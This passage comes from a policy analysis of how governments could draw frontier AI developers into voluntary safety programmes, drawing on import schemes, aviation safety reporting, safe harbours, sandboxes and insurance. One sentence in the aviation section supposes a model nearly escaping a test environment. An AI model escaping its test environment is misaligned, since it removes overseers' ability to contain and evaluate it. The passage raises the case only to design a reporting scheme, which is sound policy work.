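There are only seven large American developers, so one company's decision changes uptake by 14 percentage points. Innes and Sam used statistics to separate the motives of 325 companies, but no statistical method could do this for seven. The developers are also far more exposed to publicity than the members of 33/50 were. Innes and Sam found it hard even to get those members' names, whereas newspapers reported within weeks that Meta was the only holdout from CAISI testing.

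Frontier developers also sell to the government that asks for their cooperation, which should raise uptake beyond what the older cases suggest.

Competition works in the opposite direction, but it affects whether developers keep their pledges more than whether they sign them. A developer can sign a pledge without weakening its market position, and it feels the pressure only when a rival is about to release a better model. By comparison, a factory that cuts its emissions has higher costs but seldom risks losing its whole market.

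King and Lenox describe one industry in which self-regulation seems to have worked. American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at one another's plants. There were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could act against any that behaved badly. The institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

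Some developers also say they want regulation. Anthropic, for example, hoped its own safety policy would lead to laws. A careful developer has good reason to want rules that bind its rivals too. A company that wants regulation would not join a programme to head off a law, the motive in Segerson and Miceli's model, but it might join to set a precedent. Hardly any firms in the older cases seem to have wanted such rules, so those cases offer little evidence about this motive.

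### Forecasts for 2027

The same patterns lead to forecasts that events in 2027 could prove wrong.

| Date | Forecast | What would show that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | At least five of the accord's six signatories have said publicly that they have engaged an outside auditor | Two or more have not said so |
| 30 June 2027 | Meta has agreed to let CAISI test its models | Neither Meta nor NIST has announced an agreement |
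| 2 August 2027 | Meta has still not signed the European code, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all still signatories | The Commission's list shows that Meta has joined or that one of the five has left |
| 31 December 2027 | No more than two of the accord's signatories have published a report on their safety controls in the auditor's own words | Three or more have published one |
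| 31 December 2027 | At least one large American developer has weakened its safety framework by removing a safeguard, raising a risk threshold or adding an exception | No developer has published such a change |

Hiring an auditor by the end of December is cheap and easy to announce, and a company that missed the date would stand out among six companies. If two or more announce nothing by then, developers care less about visible deadlines than one would expect from their rush to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit.

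The accord doesn't require companies to publish what the auditor finds. A company's own summary would not count against the forecast, because the company can choose what to leave out. If three or more companies publish full reports, competition for public trust is stronger than the older cases imply. Grossman's argument that good firms disclose to distinguish themselves would then apply to AI better than it has so far.

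The forecast about CAISI rests on Meta's statement that it hoped to sign and on the awkwardness of being the last to refuse. It could easily be wrong, because the White House's August framework may have made a separate agreement unnecessary.

Meta's refusal to sign the European code should be more stable, since it has not led to any publicly known penalty. A large fine or an order to withdraw a model would change Meta's incentives. The companies that signed have little reason to leave unless the AI Office's questions begin to delay their releases, as the CFPB's did with Upstart.

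The forecast that a developer will weaken its framework is the most likely of the five to come true. OpenAI and Anthropic have already loosened theirs, and competition has not eased since. Such a change would also be easy to detect, because California law requires developers to publish important revisions.

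## Designing a programme that AI developers would join

Governments can make an optional pathway more attractive by increasing the reward or by reducing what a firm gives up to get it. A reward such as legal protection may shelter a company that has become careless, and an audit that requires almost nothing of a developer probably won't find much.

### Rewards and entry conditions for importers

Three American schemes offer faster imports to companies that keep good control of their supply chains. Two attracted hardly any members and the third has thousands, although its rewards are not obviously better.

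The FDA's Secure Supply Chain pilot covered imported medicines and was to run for two years from February 2014. The agency planned for up to 100 companies with five drugs each (FDA, *Secure Supply Chain Pilot Program*, 2013). It accepted 13 companies, including Pfizer, Merck and Novartis (Gaffney, *FDA Program to Loosen Import Restrictions for 13 Major Pharmaceutical Manufacturers*, 2014).

The FDA expected no more than seven returning applicants and two new ones for its Voluntary Qualified Importer Program (VQIP) for food in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Federal Register's *Food Safety Modernization Act Voluntary Qualified Importer Program User Fee Rate* (2025).

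The Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection started in November 2001, has thousands of members, including importers, haulage firms and foreign manufacturers. Its members accounted for more than half of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026).

| | Secure Supply Chain pilot | VQIP | C-TPAT |
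|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Up to five drugs per company | The foods named in the application | Cargo of all kinds |
| Fee | None announced | $9,620 for fiscal year 2026 | None |
| Main benefit | A better chance of release without a human review | Immediate release in most cases, limited sampling and faster laboratory results | Fewer examinations, and faster lanes at seaports and land borders |
| Members | 13 | Nine at most | Almost 11,000 |

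The size of the reward doesn't explain the difference. C-TPAT members saved $47.3 million on cargo inspections in a year, according to *CBP Publishes CTPAT 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by the logistics company Expeditors. The programme has more than 10,000 members, so the average saving was less than $4,800, about half of VQIP's fee. DocShipper, a freight company, estimates the internal cost of C-TPAT membership at $15,000 to $75,000. If that is roughly right, the average member would need at least three years to recover the cost from savings on inspections alone. Members presumably also value the faster lanes. They must also screen their business partners for security, so a haulage firm may join to keep customers who are members.

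The pilot's 12 entry conditions are a better explanation for the low turnout. Each drug had to travel from a named factory, through a named port, to a named recipient. The importer also had to have passed C-TPAT's security checks, so it was already getting faster customs clearance and had less to gain from the pilot. Pink Sheet's *FDA Secure Supply Chain Pilot Draws Small Group* suggests that the restrictive set-up may explain the turnout. The number of applicants would help to test this, but the FDA's announcement gives only the number it accepted.

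VQIP requires a current certificate for every foreign supplier of the foods an importer wants to include, according to FDA's *Voluntary Qualified Importer Program (VQIP)*. An importer with 30 suppliers would pay $150,000 for certificates if each cost $5,000, which is more than 15 times the programme's fee. A discount on the fee would hardly affect that importer's decision. The FDA offers no discount to small businesses, and it was still running the programme on the same fee-based terms in July 2026 (FDA, 2026).

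Strict conditions can leave a programme with no members. The FDA's STAR pilot offered drug companies an earlier start to the review of some applications. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA reports lack of interest, high rejection rate for its STAR program*, reports that the pilot drew six requests in three years. A company withdrew one, and the FDA rejected the other five. Yet 65 per cent of the 39 people who answered a survey at an FDA webinar had said they were interested in applying. A government that asks AI developers whether they would join a programme should treat the answers with caution.

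### What easy entry cost C-TPAT

Customs officials admit a company to C-TPAT after checking its documents, and give it some benefits before they validate its security practices. This makes entry easy, but the programme then depends on what officials do about members that fall short.

GAO found that about 4 per cent of members (480) had been involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. Nearly half of these incidents involved drugs. Members accounted for about 1 per cent of all incidents, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because 81 per cent of all incidents involved express delivery companies. The figures also leave out incidents that field offices found or that members reported themselves.

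Officials responded poorly to those incidents. The programme's guidance calls for an analysis after every incident, but officials completed only 35 analyses. One airline was involved in a seizure of prescription medicine in September 2021, and officials decided not to investigate. It was involved in 37 more incidents before they suspended it two years later. They readmitted it in April 2024, and it was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of September. Officials had also left the minimum security standards unchanged from 2001 to 2020, although a 2006 law required them to review them every year.

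An AI programme could copy C-TPAT's quick admission if its staff had clear rules for suspending members. C-TPAT struggled to keep track of its members even though it had 157 staff in July 2025, more than four times as many as the European AI Office's evaluation unit had when the Office's enforcement powers took effect.

### Confidential reports by airline staff

Device makers feared that an inspector's findings would be used against them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has a way to reduce that fear. Under its Aviation Safety Action Program, airline staff can report safety problems, including their own mistakes, largely without risk of punishment. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains the procedure.

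1. An airline, repair station or similar company signs an agreement with the FAA, usually together with a union.
2. An employee, such as a pilot or mechanic, reports a problem.
3. A committee with a representative from the company, the employees and the FAA decides whether to accept the report. If they can't agree on a report that involves an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides.
4. If they accept it, the FAA takes no action against the employee. The committee may recommend a remedy, such as training, and an employee who doesn't complete it can lose the protection.

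The FAA's *Guidelines for Excluding ASAP Reports* excludes reports that appear to involve crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or intentional falsification. If an investigation finds that none of these was involved, the committee can reconsider the report. The company's own violations go through a separate disclosure scheme, in which the FAA forgoes enforcement if the company fixes the problem promptly.

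The FAA also keeps the reports from the public. The FAA's *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected* (2023) exempts accepted reports from freedom of information requests, along with the names of the employee and the company and any statistics the company supplies. Other government agencies must promise in writing to follow the same rules before they see any of this information. The FAA argues that it probably wouldn't receive the information otherwise, and says the reports have revealed common causes of pilots leaving their assigned altitude that it could not have learned elsewhere. The agency is judging its own programme, but its claim is plausible because a pilot who corrects a small error in flight may be the only person who knows about it.

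This leaves the public with less information. Passengers can't find out which airline's staff report the most problems, and outside researchers can't check whether the remedies work. A company may also decline to fix a wider problem the committee has identified, and its reason goes only into the programme's database. The FAA can publish summaries that don't identify anyone, and keeps its legal powers over the company.

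A similar programme for AI could protect an engineer who reports that a model nearly escaped a test environment. It would need to exclude anyone who had faked test results or hidden an earlier incident. Anonymous summaries would work less well than in aviation, because there are so few frontier developers that an unusual incident might identify the company. The protection should also cover only near misses. In aviation, crashes are investigated publicly even though there is a confidential reporting system, and California already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to the state.

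### Legal protection for following a standard

Confidentiality doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by people its product has harmed. Several American states have tried to encourage good practice by offering a safe harbour, or something close to one, to companies that follow a recognised standard. The two standards lawmakers mention most are NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations* compares the states' approaches.

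| State | How its law treats such standards |
|---|---|
| Texas | A company that follows one can use this as a defence |
| Colorado, in its original AI Act | Companies using AI had to follow one, and doing so also gave them a defence against the state attorney general |
| California and New York | Frontier developers must disclose how they use standards, but get no defence for doing so |
| Montana | Companies using AI in critical infrastructure must take standards into account |

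A Colorado working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards, so a company that had adopted one to gain the defence could have lost that defence. In the decision formula, p represents this doubt.

Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect a developer from product liability lawsuits if it tested and audited its system according to the industry's best practices. The developer would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, its training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of attempts to misuse it. This is a better exchange for the public than a defence that requires only a management policy, because officials would get evidence about the product itself.

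Even without such a law, following a standard can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. Fryc concludes that companies should adopt these standards now, before any law requires it. However, in some of the cases Fryc cites, courts allowed punitive damages against manufacturers that followed industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and failed to warn people, or that resisted a safer design to save money.

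ISO 14001 and ISO 42001 both concern a company's procedures, which can be excellent even if its product is harmful, so neither standard tests whether a frontier model is dangerous.

### Private certifiers and the federal drafts

An early version of California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters of this approach hoped private experts could update their tests faster than a legislature could amend a law. Later proposals, including one in Virginia, use the term "independent verification organisations" for the certifiers.

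The main weakness is that developers choose and pay the certifier. If two certifiers give the same legal protection, a developer has a reason to pick the more lenient one, and the stricter one loses business. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lax certifier, but might not notice the problem until someone had been harmed.

Proposals in Congress differ on how much to leave to private bodies. The FRONTIER Act relies on a civilian agency. Anthropic privately circulated a different draft, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web, that draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Safety advocates called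 the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Overriding state law for every developer would do little to attract volunteers, because companies that declined the programme would benefit too. If Congress wanted to use the override as a reward, it would have to limit it to members. Members could then avoid a state's safety rules by passing the federal programme's audit, so the audit would have to be at least as demanding as the rules it replaced.

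### When protection outlasts good conduct

Suppose a developer gets a certificate in January. In June its staff discover that the model can help attackers shut down water systems, but the company keeps selling it. An attack follows in September. If the certificate still protects the company from liability, the people harmed lose their claim against a developer that knew about the danger. That protection also gave the company less reason to act in June.

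Lawmakers could attach conditions to the protection. It could cover only the risks that the certifier examined, and lapse if the company learned of a serious danger and did nothing. Courts already make a similar distinction in punitive damages cases. The protection could also expire after a year, or when the company changed the model in a way the certificate did not allow.

Each condition makes the protection less certain and therefore less valuable. Upstart's no-action letter was an extreme case, because staff could revoke it at will. A reasonable compromise is to let officials withdraw protection only for reasons listed in the law, and to have the withdrawal cover only what the company does afterwards, unless it lied to get the certificate. A company that behaves well could then rely on the protection, but its lawyers would still argue about when it learned of a danger.

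### Rewards for early joiners

Early members may also need a reward for going first, since later applicants can copy their answers. That reward could be credibility with investors. Evidence comes from regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products with real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms that entered raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards than firms that did not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. The regulator chose who could enter, so the firms it accepted may have been more promising to begin with. Comparing early entrants with later ones reduces this problem, because the regulator selected both.

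AI sandboxes have so far appealed to a different kind of company from frontier developers. Utah created one under a 2024 law. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, and a later one allowed Doctronic to automate prescription renewals. Texas also has a sandbox, where companies can test a product for up to 36 months. These agreements are useful to companies whose products would otherwise conflict with rules on medicine or other licensed work. The number of agreements is a poor measure of uptake unless we know how many companies those rules were holding back.

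The largest frontier developers have less to gain from a sandbox. They can raise billions of dollars without a regulator's endorsement, and few American rules stop them from releasing a new model, so the government has little to waive. A small developer could benefit more, if only because its customers have no other easy way to judge it.

For large developers, a say in the rules is probably a better reward. Microsoft cited direct contact with the AI Office as a reason to welcome the European code. But the first members may write tests they already know they can pass. A government can reduce that risk by letting members comment on drafts while keeping control of the final text, and by publishing what each company asked for.

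### Allowing updates without letting promises lapse

A developer that expects to release several models a year won't join a programme that requires a slow review of each release. But if the developer can rewrite its promises whenever it likes, as most safety frameworks allow, its membership is of little use to anyone else.

One solution is to tie the promise to the tests and their pass marks instead of to a particular model. A new model that passed the agreed tests could then go on sale without a new application, as with the FDA's change plans for medical devices. The developer could replace a test that had become too easy if an outside auditor confirmed that the new one was at least as demanding.

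Officials would need to respond quickly to changes outside the plan. The Secure Supply Chain pilot is a useful model, even though few companies joined it. Members had to tell the FDA about any change to their application, and the agency expected to reply within 15 business days. Upstart, by contrast, did not know how long its regulator would take. Even three weeks could be too long for an urgent security fix, so a developer should be able to release such fixes at once and report them afterwards.

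Lowering a pass mark should be harder. The programme could require 90 days' notice and a published explanation, and hold the developer to the old mark until the notice ran out. The same notice would have to apply to leaving the programme, or a developer could avoid the wait by resigning. Promises about models already on sale should continue after a member leaves. These terms make commitments harder to abandon, which might put off a developer in a close race, but without them a developer could drop its promise when it was most needed.

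### A duty for companies that decline

Governments can also make refusal less attractive by imposing a default duty, a legal requirement on every company that does not join the programme. For example, a developer might choose between a yearly audit under the programme and a separate safety assessment by the government. The European code, backed by the AI Act, works partly in this way.

The best argument for a default duty is that it solves the free-rider problem. The duty applies to each company that refuses to join, whatever the others do, so T in the decision formula no longer depends on their choices. It also covers careless developers that would never have volunteered, who may be the ones the public most needs protection from.

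One argument against a default duty is that a legislature would struggle to write a pass mark into law if Anthropic often couldn't get a clear answer from its own tests. A bad duty could make every company spend money on tests that reveal little. Enforcing it would also require staff who can assess the companies that decline to join, and if the duty were expensive, it might burden small developers more than large ones.

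These are good reasons for a modest default duty. The government could begin by requiring companies outside the programme to provide specified evidence and give its evaluators access. It could wait to set detailed pass marks until the tests improve. But if meeting the duty is much cheaper than joining, most companies will choose the duty, and the programme will fail.

### Insurance as the default duty

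Mandatory insurance is one default duty that would not require the government to write the safety rules itself. A developer that declined the audit programme would have to buy cover for the harm its models might cause. The insurer would set the premium and could demand safeguards before agreeing to insure the company.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring and conditions improve safety more than the cover weakens it. Cover can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for accidents. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes and paid for research, but in other cases they have underpriced cover to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

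Insurance may be most useful when an accident could cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $400 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $200 million of expected damage a year, so it would be worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than its $100 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss by only $50 million a year, and the company wouldn't buy it.

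If the law required insurance for the full $400 billion, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $400 million a year. The insurer could offer to halve the premium if the company adopted the safeguard, and the company would save $50 million a year after paying for the safeguard. If the law required only $50 billion of cover on top of the company's assets, the safeguard would save the company and the insurer $75 million between them, which is less than it costs. A mandate with low limits could therefore add paperwork without changing whether the company adopts the safeguard.

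Trout favours a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophic risks, with cover from a specialist insurer that the main developers would ideally own together. Each developer would then have a reason to monitor the others, because all of them would pay for any one company's accident. The mandate would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, since these leave the risk with that company. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea, though according to the article the company did not fund the research. Pricing is a bigger difficulty, because nobody has a record of frontier AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. The insurer might therefore rely on the same uncertain tests as a regulator.

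### An outside audit scheme, one term at a time

An invented example shows how these choices combine. Suppose the government invites six frontier developers to have their models and internal controls audited every year. The auditor reports to a government office, and a developer that passes gets legal protection for the risks the audit covered. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

Each developer values the protection at 40 but estimates a 0.5 chance of getting it. It values avoiding government action at 2, so the expected benefit of joining is 0.5 × 40 + 2 = 22. It puts the drawbacks at 40: 12 for transaction cost, 15 for disclosure risk, 8 for lock-in and 5 for the lost value of waiting. Joining would leave it 18 worse off, so it declines.

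The table shows what happens if the government makes one change and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Term in the formula | Result of joining | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the legal protection into a statute | p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | Loses 6 | Officials find it harder to withdraw protection from a careless member |
| Publish a standard audit plan | A falls from 12 to 8 | Loses 14 | Auditors may not look beyond the plan |
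| Keep reports of near misses confidential | D falls from 15 to 9 | Loses 12 | The public learns less |
| Agree in advance how members can update their models | L falls from 8 to 4 | Loses 14 | The plan may miss a new danger |
| Let the first members comment on the tests | W falls from 5 to 1 | Loses 14 | They may argue for easy tests |
| Impose a default duty on developers that decline | T rises from 2 to 22 | Gains 2 | The government needs a new law and enough staff to enforce it |

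Only the default duty is enough by itself to make the developer join. But the developer also joins without it if the government puts the protection in a statute, keeps near misses confidential and agrees on updates in advance. Together, these three changes turn the loss of 18 into a gain of 4. The auditor can still examine everything and report it to officials.

The government could get the same signature much more easily by letting each developer pick its own auditor, keep all the findings private and ignore any recommendation it disliked. If that cut transaction cost to 4, disclosure risk to 3 and lock-in to 1, the developer would gain 9 by joining, even without the other changes. All six developers would sign, and the government could report 100 per cent uptake.

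Suppose that a thorough audit prevents $100 million of expected harm a year at each developer, while an easy one prevents $5 million. The easy scheme would prevent $30 million a year if all six developers joined, while a thorough scheme with one member would prevent $100 million. This advantage shrinks if the only volunteers are careful companies that already find most of their own problems. If a thorough audit prevents just $20 million at each careful developer, the thorough scheme needs two such members to prevent more harm than the easy one. And if the most dangerous developer doesn't join the thorough scheme, only the default duty will apply to it.

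Legal protection makes the easy audit even worse if it leads developers to take slightly less care. If this adds $10 million of expected harm per developer, each one that joins the easy scheme causes a net $5 million of harm, and six cause $30 million. Each member of the thorough scheme would still prevent a net $90 million. Like the easy scheme, the White House accord of September 2026 leaves the findings with the company's board, but it doesn't appear to offer legal protection. Its audits may therefore achieve little, but they are less likely to make developers more careless.

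A government that can't include every safeguard should therefore protect the auditor's independence first. It could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fund that all members contribute to, so that no auditor has to please the company it examines. If this added 3 to the developer's disclosure risk, the developer would still be 1 better off joining under the package of three changes. The margin is small, and a developer with more to hide might refuse. Lowering the standard to get that developer to join would also weaken the audits of the other five.
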